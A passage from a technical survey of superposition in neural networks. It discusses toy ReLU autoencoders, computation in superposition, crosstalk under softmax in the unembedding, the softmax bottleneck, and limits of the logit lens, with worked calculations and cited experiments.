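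A more specific test is whether a network responds more readily to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change spread over several features, as it should if it filters crosstalk. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 reacts to smaller changes when they point toward another real activation vector than when they point in a random direction. Heimersheim lost confidence in this result after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), a study with Lee, showed how much such comparisons depend on the choice of random directions.

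*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the comparison with stricter controls in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers took candidate feature directions from the average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated activations at an early layer toward pairs of these directions and toward mixtures of each pair, and measured the angle needed to change a late layer by a set amount. They used these angles to estimate an exponent p. If p is 2, a mixture takes effect at the same size as a single direction, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each. If p is greater than 2, the mixture has to be larger.

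In Gemma-2-9B, the median exponent p was 2.30 for the matched-prompt directions and 2.19 for directions from a sparse autoencoder. It was between 1.97 and 2.02 for three sets of controls, including differences between randomly paired prompts. The matched-prompt result held in all six models. Superposition with filtering requires an exponent above 2, because an exponent of exactly 2 could not single out more than d directions.

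The effect is small, since at p = 2.3 an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a single direction. In a small network with known features, trained to remove noise, p was between 3 and 3.4. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features, so inexact directions could explain the lower values in language models. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that a preliminary search for directions with high p found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also note that a model might pull activations back toward the region where activations from real text lie, without treating features individually. Their result is better evidence of filtering than plateaus alone, but it does not show what the model filters out.

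### Whether training produces computation in superposition

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may find a simpler solution. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. Its error was lower than it would have been if the network had handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the other 50, which looked like computation in superposition.

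*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat et al., 2025) traces the gain to another source. The network's residual connection passed the inputs through overlapping directions, which in effect added a fixed linear mixture of the other inputs to each target. The network reduced its error by fitting this mixture. The gain grew with the size of the mixture and disappeared without it.

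Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, replied to that critique, which Heimersheim had also worked on. They removed the residual connection and otherwise changed only how training penalises errors. With squared error, the network still learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that computes only half of them.

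The change in the penalty matters because one error of 1 and four errors of 0.5 have the same total squared error, but the sum of fourth powers is 1 for the single error and 0.25 for the four smaller ones. A fourth-power penalty therefore favours many small errors over a few large ones.

The trained network resembles the theoretical constructions. Each input strongly activates five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. Small negative weights keep the other neurons at zero when only one input is active. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activation values onto another input's neurons, the second input's output was always the largest. A network with a hand-designed code of this kind and three adjustable parameters had a loss only 12% higher than the trained network's.

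Training does not always lead to such a code. *Compressed Computation* (2025), by Newgas, examines a small network trained to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. For each pair, its neurons fall into four classes according to how they respond to the two inputs, and a weighted sum of the classes approximates the AND. Low error with few neurons therefore does not show which mechanism a network uses. The 100-input experiment shows that training can produce such a code, but language models are trained with a different penalty from either of those used there, so they may not learn one.

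These toy networks have only one layer of neurons, so they don't have the errors that *Circuits in Superposition 2* identifies as the largest, which first appear in the second layer. Linsefors tried to imitate those errors by adding noise to the inputs of one-layer networks. In preliminary results, each circuit used only a few neurons, as the theory predicts, when noise was added but not without it. It remains open whether a deeper network would learn anything like the error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues.

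## Toy models trained with linear and nonlinear outputs

Proofs about linear readers establish which arrangements of features have the lowest error, but not which ones training produces. To find out, Elhage and colleagues trained the same small network with and without a ReLU at its output. They used synthetic data, so they knew the true features and could inspect the vector the network used to represent each one.

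### The same autoencoder with and without a ReLU

The network is an autoencoder that compresses a list of m feature strengths into a d-dimensional vector h and is trained to reconstruct the list from h. It reads each feature from h using the same vector that represents that feature in h, a design known as tied weights, and then adds a bias. The linear version outputs these values directly, while the nonlinear version applies a ReLU first. Each feature is independently zero with a set probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

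In the main experiment, 20 features shared 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network kept the 5 most important features and dropped the other 15, no matter how rare the features were. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions, starting with the less important features and eventually including the most important. The pattern was similar with 80 features in 20 dimensions, where each feature was 0.9 times as important as the one before.

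The two networks differ only in the ReLU, so the ReLU must account for the difference in their results. Tying the weights does not limit the linear network, because the best linear reconstruction is an orthogonal projection, which a tied network can compute exactly.

The first overlaps were opposite pairs, like the vectors 1 and −1 in the earlier one-dimensional example. When features were rarer still, their vectors formed other shapes, such as a pentagon of five features in two dimensions.

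Other nonlinear functions can also suppress crosstalk. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner analysed a tied autoencoder that raises each reading to an odd power. Cubing leaves a reading of 1 unchanged but reduces one of 0.1 to 0.001, so it needs no threshold. If features are represented in d dimensions and each is active with probability p, a linear network or one whose features do not overlap can reduce the loss by an amount of order pd. Cubing increases this reduction to order pd³ when there are more than d³ features and p is below about 1/d³. With ten dimensions, the reduction is a hundred times larger, ignoring constant factors.

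### Sharp transitions

To see when a feature enters superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 times the first's, and how often each feature was active from 100% to 1% of inputs. They compared the results with the calculated losses of three solutions: keeping only the first feature, keeping only the second, or storing both in opposite directions.

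The calculation is short if we ignore biases. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I. Dropping the second costs Ip/3 on average, because the mean square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. The opposite pair makes errors only when both features are active. Each reading is then off by the smaller of the two strengths, whose mean square is 1/6, so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6. The pair is therefore better than dropping the second feature when

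p < 2I / (1 + I)

If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, this happens below p ≈ 0.18. At that point, the second feature's vector in the best weights jumps from length 0 to length 1. The trained networks showed a similar jump.

Shi and colleagues describe a published comment in which Tom McGrath calculated the expected loss exactly and found a further, "confused feature" solution. When both features are important and often active, their vectors can point the same way, each with a length of about 1/√2, so that each reading is the average of the two strengths. By the formulas above, this solution has a lower loss than an opposite pair when the features are equally important and p exceeds 4/7. The features are independent but never negative, so without a bias their average is a reasonable guess for both. Positive crosstalk can therefore help even in this simple network.

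Whether features share dimensions depends on more than their rarity. Shi and colleagues also discuss a toy model by Scherlis and colleagues that has a quadratic objective and independent features with mean zero. In this model, features of intermediate importance share dimensions only if their kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p, and otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so it meets this condition if it is active on fewer than a third of inputs. A linear reader's error does not depend on kurtosis.

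### Many features of equal importance

In Elhage and colleagues' experiment with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. The network stored two features per dimension, as opposite pairs.

They also calculated each feature's share of a dimension, which is the squared length of its vector divided by the sum of the squared projections of all the vectors, including its own, onto its direction. The share is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 for two opposite unit vectors and 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 for three unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The shares in trained networks clustered at these values and at 3/4, for tetrahedra, and 2/5, for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these neat shapes were partly peculiar to their toy model.

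The main change in larger networks is how many features get a vector. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the ReLU autoencoder on 10,000 equally common features, with 50 active on average. In narrow networks, some features had vectors of nearly equal length and the others had vectors of almost zero length, even though all the features were statistically identical. As d increased, more features gained vectors until every feature had one. The network represented more than d features at every width, so there was superposition before and after this transition.

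Guo and colleagues explain the transition by comparing two sources of loss. Dropping a feature adds the same loss at any width, while representing it adds crosstalk, which decreases as the network gets wider. The two are equal at a width d proportional to k log(m/k), where k is the average number of active features. Well below this width, the loss is roughly proportional to k and changes little with d. Well above it, the loss grows roughly as k² and is inversely proportional to d. If some features are more common than others, the rarest get vectors last, which raises the width needed to represent them all.

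They also show that a ReLU network should always use some superposition when features are rare and independent, because adding one more feature opposite to an existing one helps more than it hurts.

The critical width closely matches a limit on what a ReLU can filter. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies the same autoencoder with features that are either 0 or 1, and examines when its nonzero outputs are exactly the active features. With suitably spread vectors and biases, this happens with high probability for random inputs with up to about d/log m active features. It can be guaranteed for every input only up to about √d active features. Guo and colleagues point out that a single thresholding step stops working at the same width below which training stops representing every feature. The amount of crosstalk that the ReLU can remove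 thus seems to limit how many features the network represents.

The amount of superposition also depends on the training method, not just the data. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, varied weight decay, a rule that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. With strong decay, a network with 1,000 features represented only about as many features as it had dimensions. When they reversed the rule so that it pushed each vector towards length 1, the network represented nearly all of them, even though the feature frequencies were the same.

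The ReLU's filtering also depends on inputs being sparse. Elhage and colleagues attacked their autoencoders by changing the input by up to a tenth of its average size. Each attack changed many features slightly, in proportion to their overlap with a chosen feature, so that their crosstalk added up. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these attacks. A bias that removes crosstalk from a few active features may fail when many weak signals shift a reading in the same direction.

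### Absolute values with too few neurons

The autoencoder only stores features and reads them back. To test whether a network can also compute with features in superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, using 40 hidden neurons. The features took values between −1 and 1, and each was 0.8 times as important as the one before. Both the hidden neurons and the outputs applied a ReLU.

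Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons are enough for 20 features. Each neuron responded to a single feature when the features were dense. When they were sparse enough, neurons responded to several features each, and the network approximated more absolute values than it could compute exactly. Neurons for the most important features tended to respond to only one, while many others had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for a few more.

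Elhage and colleagues worked out how one of these networks handled the crosstalk. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −1/2 for feature B, and output weights of 1/2 for A and 2 for B. If A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, and it correctly adds 1 to output A. If B is −1, the activation is 1/2, and the neuron correctly adds 1 to output B but also adds 1/4 to output A. With input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1, it would have added 1 to output A.

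The unequal weights reduce crosstalk in output A but increase it in output B, where the neuron adds a false 4 whenever A is 1. A second neuron activates when A is positive and subtracts enough from output B to make the total negative. The output ReLU then removes the crosstalk by setting the total to 0.

A network can seem to compute more functions than it has neurons without using superposition, as the earlier case of 100 ReLU functions and 50 neurons showed. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced that task, had already suggested that the solution might depend less on sparsity than superposition should. The absolute-value network is a more convincing example of superposition because its neurons began to share features only when the features were sparse.

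### Why correlated features can help each other

All of these experiments use independent features. Elhage and colleagues also tried features that always became active together. If there was room, the network placed their vectors at right angles. With less room it placed them close together, and with still less it stored only their sum. They concluded that superposition works better as features become sparser, and that PCA works better as features become more correlated.

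Prieto and colleagues argue that using principal components can itself be a form of superposition. They define features as being in superposition when each feature's vector overlaps with at least one other and some reader can recover every feature with at least a chosen R². The superposition is linear if a linear reader can recover the features this well, and nonlinear if only a nonlinear reader can.

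Linear superposition is possible because correlated features carry information about each other. In a tied autoencoder, the reading for feature i before the bias is

|aᵢ|² zᵢ + crosstalk

where zᵢ is the feature's strength, measured here from its average. Suppose the features are so strongly correlated that the first d principal components capture all their variation. The best linear network then reconstructs every feature exactly, so the reading equals zᵢ and

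crosstalk = (1 − |aᵢ|²) zᵢ

The crosstalk always has the same sign as the feature and is proportional to it, so filtering it out would remove part of the correct reading.

For example, suppose twelve features stand for the months and their strengths follow a cosine wave around the year, peaking at a different date in each text. The strengths then vary in only two independent ways, so two dimensions are enough to represent them. The best linear network places the twelve vectors evenly around a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6. Each feature contributes a sixth of its own reading, and crosstalk from the other eleven contributes the rest.

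This is consistent with the bound for linear readers, which assumes uncorrelated features. The twelve features overlap in two dimensions but contain only two independent quantities, so the network stores no more independent information than a linear network can.

### A circle or opposite pairs

Prieto and colleagues used artificial data with twelve features to test which arrangement training produces. Each feature was either 0 or 1, and features close together on a circle tended to be active on the same inputs. They trained autoencoders with linear and ReLU outputs at widths from 2 to 12.

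The linear networks learned the leading principal components, which place the features on a circle. Below six dimensions, the ReLU networks learned the same arrangement. From six to ten dimensions, they stored the features as opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative crosstalk. At twelve dimensions, each feature had its own direction and superposition disappeared.

Six opposite pairs need exactly six dimensions, which may explain why the change came at that size. The network paired features that were rarely active together, so the error that a ReLU cannot correct was also rare. With fewer than six dimensions, using the correlations was a better way to compress the data. A network with a ReLU therefore does not necessarily rely on it to handle crosstalk.

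Weight decay also favours the linear arrangement, because it penalises the total squared length of the vectors. Filtering requires vectors of about length 1, so the total is roughly the number of represented features. For a projection onto d principal components, the total is d. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 for filtering and 1,000 for the projection.

Strong weight decay makes the network drop many of the independent features that Liu and colleagues used, because those features have no shared structure to exploit. Correlated features can instead share short vectors and remain partly recoverable.

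### Words from Wikipedia

To find out how these two methods combine on realistic data, Prieto and colleagues used the Wikipedia word records mentioned earlier, a dataset they call Bag-of-Words Superposition. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The known features are 10,000 words, excluding ones such as "the" and "of", and their correlations come from real text. They trained autoencoders with the same tied design as before on about 1.6 million samples.

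The circle of months in the 1,000-dimensional ReLU network comes from the data. "January" appears with "February" and "December" more often than with "August", and PCA on the month entries of the raw data also arranges them in a circle. A linear readout recovered the months from the network with an R² of 0.98 even though no two of their vectors were orthogonal, so the months were in linear superposition.

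The network used both correlations and filtering to reconstruct other words. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it at about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the test samples that contained "Christmas", crosstalk from words such as "December" brought the output closer to 1. When related words appeared without "Christmas", the bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading. If all twelve months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled.

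The effect was stronger for "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members. Their R² was above 0.5 in real text but close to zero when each word appeared alone. The network was partly inferring these words from their context. This lowers its average error but makes it worse at recognising the words in unfamiliar contexts.

The arrangement of the vectors also depended on width and weight decay. With 200 dimensions, words on similar subjects formed clusters. These clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Longer passages also made the ReLU network's output easier for a linear reader to reproduce, because they contain more evidence about which words belong together.

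In an 800-dimensional network, with an accuracy threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in nonlinear superposition. About 89% of the superposed words therefore needed a nonlinear reader. The 522 words in linear superposition were fewer than the network's dimensions, so most of the network's extra capacity depended on filtering, even though the data were chosen to have realistic correlations.

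The claim that superposition needs a nonlinear filter therefore holds for sparse, uncorrelated features when the goal is to minimise squared error over all features. It is incomplete for correlated features, because a linear readout can use some of the crosstalk as evidence. The Wikipedia networks used both nonlinear filtering and this linear method, sometimes for the same word, and Prieto and colleagues do not have a general rule for when each dominates.

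Feature vectors can form a circle without linear superposition. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, so that the count returns to 0 after 112. Its number vectors formed circles even though the numbers were uncorrelated in the training data. The circles represented sines and cosines that the network used in the calculation. To tell whether a circle comes from linear superposition, one has to compare the geometry with how often the features occur together.

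### How the designs shape the results

The researcher's choice of features affects whether a network counts as using superposition. For example, twelve months that vary in only two independent ways are in linear superposition if each month is a feature, but there is no superposition if the features are the two coordinates of the time of year. In a toy model the researcher chooses the features in advance, but nobody has a definitive list of the features in a language model.

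The loss function matters as much as the ReLU. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein removed the ReLU and trained a network on 100 features in two dimensions. Each input had one target feature, with strength up to 1, and other features with strengths up to 0.1, and the loss counted only the error on the target. The network learned a direction for all 100 features. When they tested each feature alone, the largest output was the correct one for 31 of them.

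Researchers who commented on the experiment objected that ignoring false readings of the other features makes the task much too easy. The linear network still produced those readings, and picking the largest output is a nonlinear step. The experiment does show that a linear network can store overlapping vectors, and that it avoids useless overlap because the usual loss penalises false readings.

Changing the loss can also alter nonlinear networks, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found with the fourth-power penalty described earlier. Results from models trained with squared error may therefore not carry over to language models, which learn by predicting the next token.

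Some of the findings hold with a different loss. Prieto and colleagues trained a small transformer with 768 dimensions to predict which of 16,000 vocabulary items had already appeared in a text, using a loss based on probabilities. The model also developed clusters of related words and a circle of months. But its task was still to recover words from its input, which is closer to the autoencoder's task than to ordinary language modelling.

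Tied weights are another restriction, since a transformer can read a feature with a different vector from the one that represents it. They do not seem to be essential for the filtering results. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the networks in *The Persian Rug* learn the two sets of vectors separately and still end up with equally strong signals and small overlaps that average zero. Prieto and colleagues did not test whether separate vectors would change the balance between filtering and linear superposition.

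The autoencoder may differ most from a transformer in the position of its nonlinearity. It has one bottleneck, after which a ReLU immediately filters every feature's reading. The toy models show that a filter directly after a bottleneck can make superposition worthwhile, but they do not test whether a transformer's filters, which are spread across many later layers, have the same effect.

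## The unembedding as a linear readout of tokens

The end of a language model most resembles the toy autoencoders, because a nonlinear function directly follows a linear readout. The unembedding reads the final activation vector h with one vector uₜ per token. If each token counts as a feature, m is the size of the vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, while d is usually a few thousand. The token vectors therefore have to overlap, so evidence for one token also changes the logits of others.

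The logits contain all of this crosstalk, along with whatever crosstalk earlier layers left in h. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the sampling code picks either the most probable token or a random draw. If it always picks the most probable token, crosstalk is harmless unless it raises a wrong token's logit above the right one's. Training, however, uses the probabilities, which depend on every logit, so crosstalk can affect training even when the right token has the highest logit.

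### How softmax tolerates crosstalk

Suppose that only one next token, c, is correct and that the token vectors are random with length 1. If h = s·u_c represents the correct token, where s is a scale factor, then the logit of c is s. The logit of a wrong token t should be 0, but it is x = s(uₜ · u_c), which is entirely crosstalk.

Random unit vectors typically overlap by about 1/√d, so x has mean zero and variance s²/d, and it is close to normally distributed when d is large. Softmax gives the wrong token a weight of eˣ instead of the 1 it would have without crosstalk. For small x,

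eˣ ≈ 1 + x + x²/2

The x term averages zero over the wrong tokens, because those with too much weight offset those with too little. Only the x² term changes the total, so the effect is second order, and halving the overlaps reduces it to a quarter. For a normally distributed x, the exact result is

average weight of a wrong token = exp(s²/(2d))

and the probability of the correct token is about

p = eˢ / (eˢ + (m − 1)·exp(s²/(2d)))

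With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 tokens, this gives:

| Logit scale s | Typical crosstalk in a wrong logit | Average weight of a wrong token | p without crosstalk | p with crosstalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.012 | 18.1% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 0.31 | 1.050 | 99.979% | 99.978% |

The low probability at s = 10 comes from the number of tokens, not from crosstalk. The correct token has a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while the 99,999 wrong tokens would have a total weight of 99,999 even if every token had its own dimension. To get half the probability, the correct token needs a logit of ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5. At s = 20, its weight is about 485 million, so the number of wrong tokens hardly matters.

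This readout would fail if judged by squared error, because the squared crosstalk summed over all the logits is about m/d = 24 times the square of the correct logit. A ReLU with a bias would set most of these false readings to zero. Softmax keeps them all, but the exponential makes them tiny compared with the leading token, and most of their effect on the total cancels. Crosstalk also does not change which token ranks first, since the largest of 100,000 random overlaps in 4,096 dimensions is only about 0.07.

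As in attention, softmax gives much less protection when the top scores are close. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, uses the example of a sentence about pouring milk, where the next word could be "cup" or "glass" and a small change in the difference between their logits can reverse the choice. When the logits change by small amounts δₜ, the predicted distribution moves (in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between distributions) by about

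half the sum, over all pairs of tokens t and r, of pₜpᵣ(δₜ − δᵣ)²

Each pair of tokens counts in proportion to the product of their probabilities, so crosstalk has a large effect between the leading candidates and almost none among implausible tokens.

### Crosstalk and the benefit of wider models

When s²/(2d) is small, crosstalk adds about (1 − p)·s²/(2d) to the loss, so doubling the width d halves this added loss. Liu and colleagues propose that a relation like this helps explain why language models improve regularly with size.

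Their evidence starts with the ReLU autoencoder described earlier, this time with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions (d). When the network represented nearly all the features, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/d, because the average squared overlap between well-spread vectors is about 1/d. The fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three distributions of feature frequency. When strong weight decay made the network drop the rarer features, the loss depended on how often the dropped features occurred, and it followed a power law only if the frequencies did. Even in superposition, the loss falls faster than 1/d if feature frequency falls faster than about the inverse 1.5th power of rank.

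To compare this with language models, Liu and colleagues treated tokens as features. In four families of open models with up to about 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between token vectors was roughly proportional to 1/d. They fitted the models' losses with the formula

loss = C/d^α + a constant

where the constant depends on the model family and the test text. The fitted α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. An estimate from the published scaling law for the Chinchilla models gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

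The match is suggestive, but wider models usually have more layers and parameters, so the fit does not isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the loss from limited depth may shrink at a similar rate when designers increase width and depth together, but they do not know the formula for this loss. They also expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues add that measurements of the unembedding cannot be used to identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. They would prefer to test whether changing the interference changes the loss as predicted.

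The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. At s = 10, the random-vector formula predicts that widening a model from 768 to 4,096 dimensions lowers the loss by only about 0.04, but the losses of real models of those widths differ by far more. If crosstalk accounts for most of the gain, much of that crosstalk must come from features other than the next token, or from token vectors that overlap more than random ones.

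Token vectors are not random, and some of their overlap reflects tokens that can appear in the same context. Liu and colleagues point out that "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", which pulls their vectors together. Softmax may also encourage superposition, because a token with a zero vector would have a logit of 0 in every context. A model does better if even a rare token has a vector that points away from contexts where it is implausible.

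### The softmax bottleneck

The narrow unembedding also limits which sets of probabilities a model can produce. The logits for n contexts form a table with n rows and m columns. As in the earlier rank argument, each entry is a dot product of d-dimensional vectors, so the table's rank is at most d. The logits for all contexts therefore lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the m-dimensional space of scores, regardless of how the earlier layers work. This restriction is called the softmax bottleneck, and *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) cites work that used it to extract information about models through their public interfaces.

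The bottleneck rules out some distributions over tokens. Suppose four tokens have vectors of length 1 in a plane, pointing north, east, south and west. North and south are equally likely only if h has no north–south component, which makes both their logits 0. If h then points east, the token for east is more likely than either, and if h is zero, all four are equally likely. North and south therefore can't each have more than a quarter of the probability. Moving the vectors only shifts the limit to another pair or to a single token.

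Predicting one token with confidence is much easier. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give any single token a probability arbitrarily close to 1, whatever the vocabulary size. If the token vectors are placed around a circle, a long enough h pointing at the chosen token's vector achieves this.

The required width grows with the number of plausible tokens, which corresponds to k here. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) studies distributions that divide the probability equally among k tokens. With a large vocabulary and an ideal choice of h, representing every such distribution takes 2k dimensions. If h is slightly inaccurate, the requirement grows by a factor of about log(m/k), giving the same k log(m/k) scaling as sparse recovery. A context with 100 equally likely continuations would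 need only 200 dimensions in the ideal case, far fewer than large models have.

Other results suggest that the bottleneck limits expressiveness only slightly. Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a random unembedding can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. Izzo (2026) tested the limit on real text in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, using about 84,000 passages from the training data of the Pythia models. Izzo counted which tokens followed each passage and fitted a table of logits with a rank of 2,560, the width of a mid-sized Pythia model. The fitted table matched the counts far better than even the largest trained Pythia model did, so the rank limit was not the main source of the models' errors. However, the models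 made about 300 billion predictions during training, and a table covering many more contexts might need a higher rank.

The bottleneck may do more harm during training. For each prediction, training computes a gradient with m entries, which specify how each logit should change. Multiplying this gradient by the transposed unembedding gives d numbers that specify how h should change, and these are passed back to the earlier layers. Any part of the gradient that is orthogonal to the unembedding's columns is lost. In five model families, Godey and Artzi found that 95 to 99% of the gradient's length was lost this way. Some loss is unavoidable, since no change to h can produce most patterns of change in the logits. But relatively few well-chosen directions would capture 50 to 70% of the gradient, so trained unembeddings pass on much less than they could.

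To see whether this slows learning, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with the same 4,096-dimensional transformer but unembeddings of different ranks, from 32 to 4,096. The full-rank model reached the rank-32 model's final loss with a sixteenth as many training tokens. Lower rank limits both what the models can express and what they can learn, and this experiment does not separate these effects. Their second experiment comes closer to doing so, using an invented language in which every text repeats a single symbol. Some choice of weights models this language almost perfectly at any vocabulary size. A 576-dimensional model learned it with small vocabularies but failed with 131,072 symbols at every learning rate they tried.

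In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) then added a second output that predicts the next token by pointing to an earlier position in the text, which gives the gradient another route. With this output, models with 1.7 billion parameters reached the final loss of ordinary models 1.25 to 2 times faster, depending on the type of attention. The second output also makes copying easier, but predictions improved even for tokens that the models did not copy.

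Ambiguous contexts, which have several plausible next tokens, make training harder. Zucchet and colleagues analyse an unembedding that has to store the right logits for n contexts with random activation vectors. Each context's logits pick up crosstalk from all the others. When the signal is 1, the variance of this crosstalk is about nk/(dm), where k is the number of plausible tokens per context, d is the number of dimensions and m is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 tokens, the variance reaches 1 at about 410 million contexts if each has one plausible token, and at about 41 million if each has ten. Ambiguous distributions also take longer to learn, because each plausible token appears less often as the observed answer. With ten plausible tokens, the gap between plausible and implausible logits at first grows a tenth as fast as with one. Zucchet and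 colleagues found the same pattern of errors in language models trained on real text.

### The logit lens

Researchers also use the unembedding as a ready-made set of linear probes for earlier layers. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an intermediate activation vector and lists the tokens with the highest scores. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the prediction the model would make if later layers added nothing to the residual stream.

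Crosstalk can dominate such a list. An intermediate vector contains many features unrelated to the next token, and each one overlaps slightly with every token vector. Suppose that, in 4,096 dimensions, a vector contains one token's direction and 100 unrelated features in random directions, each at strength 1. Crosstalk in each logit is typically about 0.16, and the highest of 100,000 unrelated tokens scores about 0.7, so the real token usually comes first. With 400 unrelated features, typical crosstalk doubles to 0.31, and about 70 unrelated tokens score higher than the real one. The lens would also produce a list of top tokens for a vector that contained no token direction.

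Features that many inputs share can have an even stronger effect. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) applies the lens to vectors that summarise whole texts, and the top tokens are mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "in". In an example with a Mistral model, after some directions were filtered out, the top tokens included "hidden", "activation" and "lens". The unfiltered vector already contained this information about the text, but stronger contributions to common tokens hid it.

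The unembedding may also be a poor match for earlier layers, which may write a token in a different direction from the one the last layer uses to read it. The tuned lens addresses this by fitting a linear map and a bias for each layer, which in effect gives every token a new readout vector at that layer. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a newer alternative, the J-lens, whose map is the average effect of small changes in a layer on the final vector. Both lenses can correct a systematic mismatch between layers, but neither can filter crosstalk because both are linear.

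Even with a better readout, it is unclear what the top tokens mean. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used the tuned lens and found that the top token in early layers was usually among the ten most frequent tokens, which the paper interprets as an early statistical guess. But the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it would also favour frequent tokens whenever a layer gave it little information about the next token. A token that ranks highly at one layer may disappear later, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out, and information that later layers depend on may never appear among the top tokens.

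### Directions the unembedding barely reads

Much of what the logit lens misses lies in directions that have little effect on the logits. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding finds d perpendicular directions and ranks them by how far a unit step along each one moves the logits. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) calls the lowest 5% of these directions the "dark space".

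The relation between a direction's variance and its effect on the output differs between models. According to *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026), GPT-2's final layer has most of its variance in one or two directions, but keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance raised perplexity from 29 to 269. In Pythia and Qwen models, the directions with the most variance at the final layer roughly coincided with those that mattered for the output. Guda found that the angle between the predicted token's vector and the main directions of variation averaged 84 to 87 degrees over the layers of ten models. Guda takes this as a sign that models keep most of the residual stream's variation away from the readout. But random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the angle alone is weak evidence.

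Later layers use the weakly read directions. Kuleshova and colleagues swapped the lowest 5% of components between sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the model's accuracy at copying the repeated half by up to 95%. Swapping other components that did similar damage to ordinary prediction had much less effect on copying. When the model was given passages that contradicted well-known facts, shuffling the weakly read components between positions in four later layers reduced the share of answers that followed the passage from 88% to 22%, but hardly changed recall of facts without a passage. The effects were smaller in Llama 3.1. Crosstalk in these directions could therefore disrupt how a model uses context even if it barely changes the logits at the layer where it arises.

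Weakly read directions can also affect predictions through the final normalisation. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes "entropy neurons", which write almost entirely into directions that the unembedding barely reads. Their output makes h longer, so normalisation shrinks the part that produces the logits. If a neuron adds an unread component perpendicular to the rest of h and equal to it in length, all the logits shrink to about 71% of their size, and the model becomes less confident.

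The size of a change in the logits can also be misleading, because softmax gives most weight to differences between the leading candidates. In ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, Xu replaced the part of the final vector in the lowest 5% of directions with its average value. This changed the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities and raised the loss several times as much. These directions contained several times the expected share of the difference between the two leading tokens' vectors. Crosstalk there can therefore change whether the model predicts "cup" or "glass" while hardly changing the other logits. A tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss.

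## Interference weights on the linear paths of a trained transformer

Crosstalk in an activation vector varies with the input, but the overlaps that cause it are fixed in the model's weights. On a linear path, these overlaps appear as interference weights, which are virtual weights that don't improve the model's predictions and may make them worse. In a small enough transformer, researchers can compute every virtual weight, remove some of them and measure how the predictions change.

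### Why connections overlap as well as features

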